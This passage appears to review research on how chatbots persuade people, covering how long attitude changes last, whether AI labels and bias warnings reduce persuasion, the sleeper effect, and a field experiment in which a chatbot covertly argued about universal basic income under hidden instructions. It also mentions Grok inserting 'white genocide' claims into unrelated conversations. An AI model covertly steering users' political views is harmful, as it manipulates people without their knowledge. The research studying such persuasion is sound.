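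None of these studies was designed to explain why persuasion lasts longer on some subjects than on others, so any explanation must rely mainly on comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

Some changes of mind may last because people thought carefully about the arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people sometimes work through an argument and sometimes rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds confident or expert. The model predicts that attitudes based on careful thought last longer and stand up better to counterarguments. A chatbot could persuade people in either way, because it gives them reasons to examine and also sounds fluent and confident.

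The prediction fits the difference between newspaper articles and television adverts, since reading an article usually takes more thought. It explains the differences between chatbot studies less well. The conspiracy conversations lasted 8.4 minutes and the British policy conversations about nine, yet how much of their effect remained afterwards was very different. GPT-4o's written messages on policy also kept a larger share of their effect than its conversations did, although a conversation requires people to think of replies. But length is a crude measure of thought, because someone defending a theory they have believed for years may think harder than a paid participant discussing an unfamiliar policy.

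Sheen's thesis tests more directly whether careful thought about an argument is responsible for attitude change, but the results are ambiguous. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while people who remembered the argument accurately had not changed more than others. This may be evidence against careful thought as the cause, but people can think an argument through, keep the conclusion and forget the reasons. The conversation may also be vivid to some people because it changed their minds.

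Another possibility is that people retain the facts they learn. Someone who believes that a building could not have collapsed without explosives may learn how fire weakens steel, and that explanation will still be true weeks later. An opinion about a policy, however, depends on weighing many considerations. A chatbot can draw someone's attention to a few of them, but the person's usual concerns are likely to return.

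There is good evidence that facts cause most of the immediate reduction in conspiracy beliefs. In the antisemitism study, the warning without evidence reduced confidence by only about 4 points compared with the unrelated chat, while the full conversation reduced it by 13. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most of the changes. Rabb and colleagues cite it as evidence that the factual content is the main cause.

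However, what persuades people at first may not be what makes the change last. The antisemitic theories were factual claims too, and about half of that effect had gone within six weeks. The British chatbots also relied heavily on information, and their effects faded even faster. Still, the most plausible reason why reductions in conspiracy belief have outlasted changes in policy views is that people remember the facts they learned. They might remember false claims as well, since people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did.

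A change of mind may also last because nobody argues against it afterwards. A voter who talks to a pro-Harris chatbot then goes back to news, adverts and friends, some supporting each candidate, while someone who gives up a theory about the moon landings may not hear about the subject again for months. Contrary messages can undo persuasion quickly, and a correction did so within minutes in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues.

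But differences in later exposure explain the pattern poorly. The British conversations covered policies that most people rarely hear about, yet they kept little more of their effect than conversations about Harris and Trump during a presidential campaign. The canvassers' effect in Miami survived counterarguments. Conspiracy believers may also keep reading the websites that first convinced them, so what they see afterwards need not favour the correction. To test this explanation properly, researchers could send opposing messages to a randomly chosen group of participants over the following month and compare how fast the effect fades in each group.

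Support from other people could also help a change of mind last, for example if friends agree with the new view or a campaigner calls again. But the evidence comes mostly from repeated messages, not from support by friends. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), short reminders about accuracy made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. This suggests that corrections fade partly because people stop thinking of them, which a reminder from any source could fix. Social support cannot be essential, since the effect in Miami lasted three months after a single doorstep conversation with a stranger.

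A view that someone adopts after talking to a chatbot might gain some social support if they repeat it in public. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the model. Among those who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, the share willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points, and the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24. The case for a theory had much smaller effects on posting, even though it changed private belief by a similar amount with most models. People who post against a theory may attract agreement that strengthens their new view, or they may lose an argument with their friends and go back to the theory.

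## Testing whether trust in the source matters

People may reject a sound argument because they distrust whoever is making it. If they treat chatbots the same way, a label such as "AI-generated" could protect them from unwanted persuasion, but distrust could also lead them to reject a useful correction. Researchers can study this by asking participants how much they trust a chatbot, or by randomly giving them different information about it, which psychologists call a source cue.

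### Why measuring trust is not enough

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, and later Lin and colleagues, found that people who distrusted AI changed their minds less after talking to it. Other traits could affect both trust and persuasion, so this does not show that distrust made them harder to persuade.

For example, suppose that 1,000 voters talk to the traffic-charge chatbot. Half are open-minded and move by 12 points, and half are stubborn and move by 4, whether or not they trust it. If 400 of the open-minded voters and 100 of the stubborn ones trust the chatbot, those who trust it move by (400 × 12 + 100 × 4) ÷ 500 = 10.4 points on average, and those who don't move by 5.6. Trust seems to add 4.8 points, although it has no effect.

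One trait that could mislead researchers in this way is collective narcissism, an inflated pride in one's nation combined with sensitivity to criticism of it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that people's scores on this trait were related both to their trust in a chatbot and to how much it persuaded them.

Asking about trust after the conversation adds another problem, since people may trust a chatbot because it has convinced them. Mediation analysis, which splits a cue's effect into a part that runs through trust and a remainder, solves neither problem. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4 and told some of them that they were talking to a human. The human label reduced confidence in the theory by 5.9 points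 more than an AI label did. It also raised ratings of the speaker's neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with 5.65 points less confidence. Multiplying 0.68 by 5.65 gives 3.8 points, so neutrality appears to explain about two-thirds of the label's effect.

The 0.68 is a causal estimate because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but the 5.65 is only a correlation between two things that participants reported after the debate. If the human label had persuaded people in some other way, and they then rated the speaker as neutral because they had come to agree, the analysis would give much the same result. The same caution applies to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which proposes that trust links a chatbot's personalisation to its influence.

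Liu and colleagues asked about trust before the conversation, so persuasion could not have affected the answers, but other traits could have. They dropped a planned mediation analysis because their cue had no overall effect on attitudes.

Randomly assigning the cue makes the groups alike, on average, in openness and everything else. Researchers still need to check that the cue changed trust. If it didn't, equal persuasion in both groups is no evidence that trust is unimportant. A cue can also have other effects; a warning about bias, for instance, may prompt people to look for counterarguments. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the cue, and trust is only one possible reason for that effect.

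### Competence and intentions

People may trust a chatbot's competence but not its intentions. A voter may believe that a chatbot knows the traffic figures, for example, and still suspect that the city told it to leave out the drawbacks. Liu and colleagues used an eleven-item questionnaire to measure the two kinds of trust separately. They call trust in competence "functionality trust" and trust in goodwill and integrity "human-like trust". A single question about trust in AI combines them and may miss a change in one.

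### Labels that name an origin

Early experiments on AI labels gave mixed results. Noels and colleagues describe one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, and another in which the penalty was minimal for messages matched to the reader's personality. But how persuasive people think a text is can differ from how much it changes their views.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the change in opinion itself in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 points less with the AI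 label than with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference −2.9 to 0.8), and 0.1 points more than with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). The comparison with no label is the relevant one for policy, because a labelling law would normally leave human writing unlabelled. The interval for that comparison rules out the AI label reducing the persuasive effect by more than about a fifth.

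Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's label changes how persuasive it is in conversation. They introduced GPT-4o to 955 people as either an AI or an "expert", and it argued against a belief each person held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. However, "expert" does not necessarily mean a human, and in comments afterwards, 45 per cent of that group clearly thought they had talked to a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI.

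Unlike Boissin and colleagues, Ballot and colleagues found that a debate's effect depended on whether it was labelled as being with an AI or a human. They recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and made the human label more believable with invented backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Compared with a chat about the fire service, the AI-labelled debate reduced confidence by 7.9 points and the human-labelled one by 13.8.

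The true gap may be smaller than 5.9 points. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they were talking to a human. These were about a third of the otherwise eligible people in that group, and the researchers had no reason to remove similar people from the AI-label group. If the doubters had moved as far as the AI-label group did, about 7 points, including them would have reduced the gap to 4.0 points. If they had not moved at all, the gap would have been 1.7 points.

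Still, greater trust in the human's competence is unlikely to explain whatever gap remains, because the supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of them an obvious authority on COVID-19. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because health is a more personal subject and because people had since become warier of chatbots.

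Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's stated nationality affects how well it persuades. In April 2026, 403 Americans read about a new chatbot, either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", and then debated government surveillance or social media with it for three rounds. Both chatbots were actually GPT-4o, which always argued against the participant's view. People trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" model less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but trusted its competence just as much. Attitudes moved by 10.4 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages that participants wrote disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

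Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. It ruled out differences above 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest their sample could reliably detect. Their published results imply this is about 5 points, or half the average change. The label could therefore have reduced persuasion by a quarter without the researchers noticing.

### Warnings about bias and persuasion

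DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more pointed cue. GPT-4.1 tried to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank screen;
- a general notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts;
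- a warning that the training data favoured the political party they opposed;
- a similar warning with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of Altman with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with the plain party warning, and by 0.86 with the version about Altman. The Altman version thus reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (16 to 40). Among people who had strongly held the misconception, the share who gave it up completely dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. Warned participants still engaged with the chatbot, and those who saw the version about Altman wrote more and argued more.

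In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand warned participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present one side of an issue selectively. The warning did not mention political parties. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political topics with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (37 to 60). Also telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance.

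The reduction looks smaller in points. It was 1.8 points for housing and 3.2 for the other topics, and it averaged 2.1 across both studies, a quarter of the average 8.4-point change in the groups without a warning. The two averages weight topics differently depending on how much people moved, so "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests. But the percentages in both warning studies could also be too low, because they are based on the change in ratings from before to after the conversation. Some of that change is probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent.

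### When a source cue matters

| What people learned about the source | Participants | Trust or perceived neutrality | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not a human policy expert (Gallegos and colleagues) | 1,601 | Not compared | No significant difference |
| AI, not an "expert" (Boissin and colleagues) | 955 | Not compared | No significant difference |
| AI, not a student, journalist or trainee (Ballot and colleagues) | 554, including a control group | AI seemed less neutral | 43% lower, perhaps less |
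| Chinese, not American (Liu and colleagues) | 403 | Less trust in intentions | No significant difference |
| Biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 2,144 | Slightly less trust in AI | 28% lower |
| May have been instructed to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 3,208 | No significant change in general trust | About half as much |

A plausible explanation is that a cue reduces persuasion when it gives people reason to think the argument is unfair, and does little when it only names an origin. The best evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, because they compared different warnings within one experiment. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice about bias. That notice presented bias as a flaw that designers try to fix, so participants had little reason to expect a case slanted against them. Orchinik and Rand's warning gave its readers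 such a reason without naming a party.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Ballot and colleagues' labels named only the source, yet persuasion differed between them. Their participants did see the "AI" as less neutral, so the label may have implied unfairness to people already suspicious of official advice about COVID-19. But if researchers assume that any effective cue must have challenged fairness, no result could contradict the explanation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. The study tested warnings about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Detailed warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably weaken the influence of its advice. People may have less desire to resist a biased adviser who takes their side.

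The Chinese label is also weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. That study's equivalence test treated differences of up to 5 points as equivalent, and a 28 per cent reduction would have been only 2.9 points. A fairer comparison would use the same model and issues throughout and randomly assign people to no cue, a Chinese label or a warning that the model will present one side. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points between any two groups would take about 490 people in each, using the earlier sample-size formula and a standard deviation of 14 points. The issues should include some on which China has an obvious interest, such as Taiwan, because the model's Chinese origin would then suggest a motive.

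In all these experiments, participants also had only one short exchange and rated their views immediately afterwards. People may stop noticing a label they see every day, and they may forget a warning before they forget the argument.

### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in persuasion that occurs when people remember a message but no longer connect it with a source they distrusted. The name comes from a 1949 study of American army films. Suppose a voter reads a strong case for the traffic charge and raises her rating from 50 to 60. She then learns that a company selling the toll cameras paid for the text, so she goes back to 50. Six weeks later, she remembers that a similar charge cut traffic in another city but no longer connects this with the company, and her rating rises to 54.

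*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) traces how the explanation changed. Psychologists first thought that people forget the source, but a 1951 experiment found that most could still name it. Psychologists then proposed that people remember both the source and the message but don't connect them. Pratkanis and colleagues argue instead that the message and the warning push opinion in opposite directions, and that the warning's influence fades faster.

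An actual rise in persuasion over time is an absolute sleeper effect. In a relative sleeper effect, nobody becomes more persuaded, but a trusted source loses its advantage because its influence fades more. Relative effects are much easier to find. In seven tests with 656 people, Gillig and Greenwald found only those. Gruder and colleagues then set out four conditions for an absolute effect:

1. The message would be persuasive on its own.
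2. The warning cancels that persuasion completely.
3. People stop connecting the warning with the message.
4. They do so while the message still has some influence.

In their 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues obtained the sleeper effect reliably only when people noted the main arguments, received the warning after the message and then immediately rated the source's trustworthiness. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and reached similar conclusions. Persuasion increased more over time when both the arguments and the warning had a strong initial impact, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came after the message.

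An absolute sleeper effect is therefore unlikely after the chatbot warnings tested so far. Participants saw the warnings before the conversation, and the warnings left much of the persuasion intact. Suppose a conversation moves people by 9 points without a warning and 4.5 with one, and 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month. Even if everyone has forgotten the warning by then, the remaining effect would be only 3.6 points, less than the warned group's initial 4.5. Support in the warned group can rise only if the warning initially removes more of the effect than a month of forgetting does.

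Corrections after a conversation come closer to the conditions for a sleeper effect. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a chatbot argued persuasively for a conspiracy theory, and a rebuttal then pushed belief below its starting point. If there were a sleeper effect, belief would rise again over the following weeks. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) raises the same concern about "disputed" tags on false news stories, since people may later see the story without its tag. Researchers who test only a tag's immediate effect could miss a later rise in belief.

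Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, report a delayed change that they compare to a sleeper effect. Some of their 527 American participants argued against their own political view with a chatbot. These participants' general tendency to consider other people's perspectives did not change during the session but had risen by 0.17 standard deviations two weeks later. The analysis was unplanned, and the comparison group that wrote an essay without AI had only 10 people. The result also differs from the classic effect because the outcome was empathy and there was no distrusted source whose influence could fade. Arguing the other side may take time to affect people.

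### Testing trust and persistence together

To look for a sleeper effect with language models, researchers could have people talk to the same chatbot, then randomly give each person a reason to trust or distrust it. They would also randomly assign each person to give their opinion either immediately or a month later. Control groups would have an unrelated chat and give their opinions at the same two times. The table shows invented effects, in percentage points, relative to the control group asked at the same time.

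| Possible result | Trusted, now | Trusted, later | Distrusted, now | Distrusted, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source never matters | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Distrust reduces persuasion throughout | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Relative sleeper effect | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Absolute sleeper effect | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Distrust makes persuasion fade faster | 9 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The gap between the trusted and distrusted sources' effects can shrink without a sleeper effect. When distrust reduces persuasion throughout, the gap still falls from 3 points to 1 because both effects fade to a third of their size. In the relative sleeper effect, the distrusted source keeps half of its effect while the trusted one keeps a third, so the gap disappears.

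These patterns are hard to tell apart in practice. With a standard deviation of 20 points at follow-up, researchers would need about 6,300 people per group to distinguish a remaining gap of 1 point from none. The absolute effect is easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 point to 4 would require responses from about 970 people in each of four groups (the distrusted source and the control, measured immediately and at follow-up). If 60 per cent return after a month, researchers would have to recruit about 1,620 people for each follow-up group.

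The design is most likely to find an effect if the arguments are strong and the cue comes after the conversation. At the follow-up, researchers should ask people for their opinion before asking whether they remember the source, since a reminder could renew their distrust. The cue should be true, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's were. If it is false, researchers must either correct it immediately, which ruins the follow-up, or leave people misinformed for a month.

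### Trust that grows with use

Outside experiments, people often form their view of a chatbot over months of use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) argues that single-session studies could underestimate persuasion if trust grows over time. People may also rely too much on a chatbot when they never learn whether its answers were right, and they rarely get that feedback on political arguments. In the earlier quiz study, however, Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions.

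*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, one had a profile of the person from a survey, and one had no personal information. People's ratings of the chatbot's competence, its usefulness and how close they felt to it rose by a little over half a point between the first day and the last. The rise was about equal in all three versions, so personalisation was not the cause.

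After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from the two personalised versions, perhaps because it felt intrusive for a new chatbot to know so much about them. Willingness rose in every group over the week, fastest with the survey-based version.

The study cannot show how much of the increase came from using the chatbot, because everyone used it for five days. People may also have grown used to the questions, and the analysis left out the tenth of participants who dropped out. The chatbot also didn't try to change anyone's political views, so higher ratings need not mean greater persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, collected weekly trust ratings before the persuasion began and measured trust again at the end. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could randomly assign half of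 participants to use a chatbot for ordinary help for a week before it argues for a policy, while the other half use it for the first time when it makes that argument.

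## Testing persuasion in ordinary use: field experiments

Survey experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, so their results may not hold in daily life, where people receive no such payment. The psychologist Carl Hovland discussed this problem in his 1959 paper *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*. Experiments had often found that messages changed people's opinions, while surveys of people who encountered such messages in the mass media found little change. One of his explanations was that participants in an experiment have to listen, whereas people at home mostly choose messages they already agree with.

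Studies that pay people to talk with chatbots could overstate persuasion for a similar reason. In ordinary use, few people raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that keeps raising one itself may put them off. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. But paid studies could also understate persuasion, because people may trust their usual chatbot more than an unfamiliar one, and their usual chatbot could repeat its arguments for months.

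To test persuasion in ordinary use, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot and had it slip arguments into everyday conversations. They published the results in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and participants could import a summary of their preferences from a chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, they did small paid tasks with it, such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

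The researchers then randomly assigned the 3,160 people who were still active to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income;
- 1,106 people used the chatbot without those instructions;
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

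A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI developers have also shown interest in it, so they might plausibly want to promote it. The chatbot had hidden instructions to mention the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The researchers randomly assigned a side to people who started out neutral.

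In the final survey, 81 per cent of each group answered three questions about basic income, had a chat inside the survey, and then answered the questions again. The chat was about autumn for everyone except the third group. The third group had used an ordinary chatbot until that chat, so the researchers added it to the control group when they measured the covert effect.

| Treatment | Effect (SD, 95% interval) | Movement on a five-point scale | Effect on a yes-or-no item (pp, 95% interval) |
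|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.05 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.49 | 21 (17 to 25) |

The yes-or-no item counts support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. One overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect is significant on the researchers' registered one-sided test, a test only for movement towards the chatbot's side, but its ordinary confidence interval touches zero. Weekly surveys on one of the three questions detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

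### Whether people missed the message or ignored it

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the message at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

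The effects in the table are intent-to-treat effects, which average over everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they received it. To estimate the complier effect, the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it, researchers divide the intent-to-treat effect by how much assignment increased the share of people who received it. For example, if an instruction reaches half of a group and moves those people by 2 points, while nobody else moves, the intent-to-treat effect is 1 point. Dividing 1 by 0.5 gives a complier effect of 2 points.

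For this calculation, Velez and colleagues counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey, so

complier effect = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

with a confidence interval from 0 to about 0.14. If people had moved so little only because the message seldom reached them, the complier effect would be close to the 0.36 of an overt conversation. It is about a fifth of that. The tenfold gap between the treatments is therefore roughly a factor of two, because only about half the covert group received the argument, multiplied by a factor of five, because the argument did much less to those who received it.

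The calculation relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the hidden instructions affected attitudes only through the conversations that the researchers counted. This may not be quite true, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income but hedged, and its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the benefits. If hedged mentions also moved people towards the assigned side, the true effect of a counted conversation is smaller than 0.07, and if they moved people the other way, it is larger. The second assumption is that nobody would have heard the argument from the ordinary chatbot but missed it under the hidden instructions. This is easy to accept, since fewer than 1 per cent of the other two groups had such a conversation.

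The covert message may have done little because it was so short and people had come to talk about something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect straight away. The complier effect was 0.14 among people who had given the chatbot an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.09 with a seven-day window. This comparison was unplanned, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, but the result fits the rapid early fading that follows overt conversations.

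Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not lead to more persuasion. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was not persuaded more. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because a study of this size could not detect the difference we would expect. The covert group as a whole had an average of 1.21 persuasive conversations and an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If every conversation had the same effect, the two thirds would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

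The models were able to persuade people in a separate test before the launch. Single conversations about basic income shifted paid participants' views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could select instead.

### When people were paid to raise the topic

A side test suggests that hidden instructions work better when the topic reliably comes up. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot a hidden instruction either to make the positive case about social media and mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Attitudes in the positive group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than in the balanced group. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no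 longer detectable.

The chatbot's aim was as well hidden in the side-test as in the main experiment, so secrecy alone does not explain the small effect on basic income. But the researchers had not preregistered the side-test, and the two issues differ. The answers to individual questions are also consistent with the earlier finding that changes in factual beliefs tend to outlast changes in attitude. Participants in the positive group were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of that difference remained eight weeks later. Their overall judgement of whether social media does more good than harm changed less at first, and the change was soon undetectable.

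### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, people with the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences are small, and each only just reached significance after a correction for testing many questions at once. By contrast, participants rated the overt conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn for trying to persuade them.

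The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether real customers would leave.

People who trusted the chatbot before the treatment moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), and the researchers did not assign trust at random, so the study does not show whether months of familiarity make a chatbot more persuasive.

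### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to use the chatbot and added features that steered conversation towards the economy. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more polarised issue or without those features. But they also list reasons why the effect might be larger elsewhere. They deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, and did not train the model to persuade or give it slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks and knew they were in a study.

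The restraint probably mattered a good deal. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers used a classifier to count conversations in which the chatbot could have raised basic income. They found about 18 per participant over the eight weeks, and the covert chatbot raised it in only 11 per cent of them. A company less worried about discovery could have made its case several times as often, but users and outsiders would have been more likely to notice. The researchers point out that auditors could check whether a chatbot's answers become more political by regularly sending it the same questions.

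It is unknown how long either treatment's effect lasted. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### How often politics comes up

A chatbot has the easiest opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an article in a newsletter about AI and democracy, used data that Anthropic had released for April and May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day.

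| Period in 2026 | What counts | Share of conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics is the main topic | About 0.5% | Free Systems |
| Late September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Anthropic |
| August and September | Midterm elections, on the experimental platform | 0.74% | Velez and colleagues |
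| Election Day | Touches on politics | About 10% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% | Anthropic |

These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation can be much higher. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had a 0.51 per cent chance of being about elections, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34 per cent. The real proportion is probably lower because people who follow politics closely will account for many of these conversations. By Zaller's reasoning, these people are also hard to persuade.

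Averages over ordinary weeks also leave out the days that matter most to a campaign. The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. Free Systems found a smaller rise before the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. In eight states that voted in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20 per cent relative to 22 states that voted later.

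Most people wanted information, and only 3 per cent of political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less publicized contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters know least about these, and the large effect among strong opponents of the Massachusetts psychedelics measure suggests that views on such questions can change a lot. A slanted chatbot might therefore have more influence on a local tax vote than on a Senate race, although nobody has tested this in the field.

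### Multiplying exposure by effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues multiply the share of people a persuasive message reaches by its effect on them, and allow for the cost of getting their attention. According to Simon, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than the price of generating text might suggest, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

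Text messaging was the closest thing to a real trial of chatbot campaigning in the 2026 US midterms. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns used chatbots that could hold thousands of text conversations a day, mainly to learn what voters cared about and sometimes to change their minds. A Republican strategist said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person almost always wrote the first text, and the chatbot took over if the voter replied.

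Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. One campaign reported a reply rate of only 1.7 per cent. If 1 per cent of the people texted have a real conversation, and it moves them 9.4 points, as in the British experiments, the average movement among everyone texted is about 0.09 points. Even this may be too high, because the British participants were paid for their attention.

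None of these figures shows whether the conversations changed anyone's vote. To find out, researchers could randomly choose which voters get a text, but so few people reply that detecting an average effect of 0.09 points would take about 234,000 people per group, according to the earlier sample-size formula with a standard deviation of 11 points. Researchers would need far fewer people if they waited for replies and then randomly assigned those who replied to a persuasive chat or an unrelated one. If the persuasive chat moves them by 9 points, 24 people per group are enough. Multiplying the result by the reply rate then gives the average effect on everyone texted. The Miami canvassing study used a similar approach.

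Such a trial would also have to follow disclosure rules. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Experiments on AI labels suggest that disclosure alone may not make the chatbot much less persuasive, but it could reduce the number of people who reply. Josh Justice, who runs a traditional texting company, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical. He said a disclaimer helps but defeats the original purpose of texting them.

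### Is real-world persuasion missing?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if chatbots were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, their influence would be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. About 90 per cent of that was Republican money, yet Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models covered five, some of which had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

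Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have agreed in advance to give their attention, while in real life a persuader has to win it. The basic income experiment supports this, although the message also had little effect on the people it reached.

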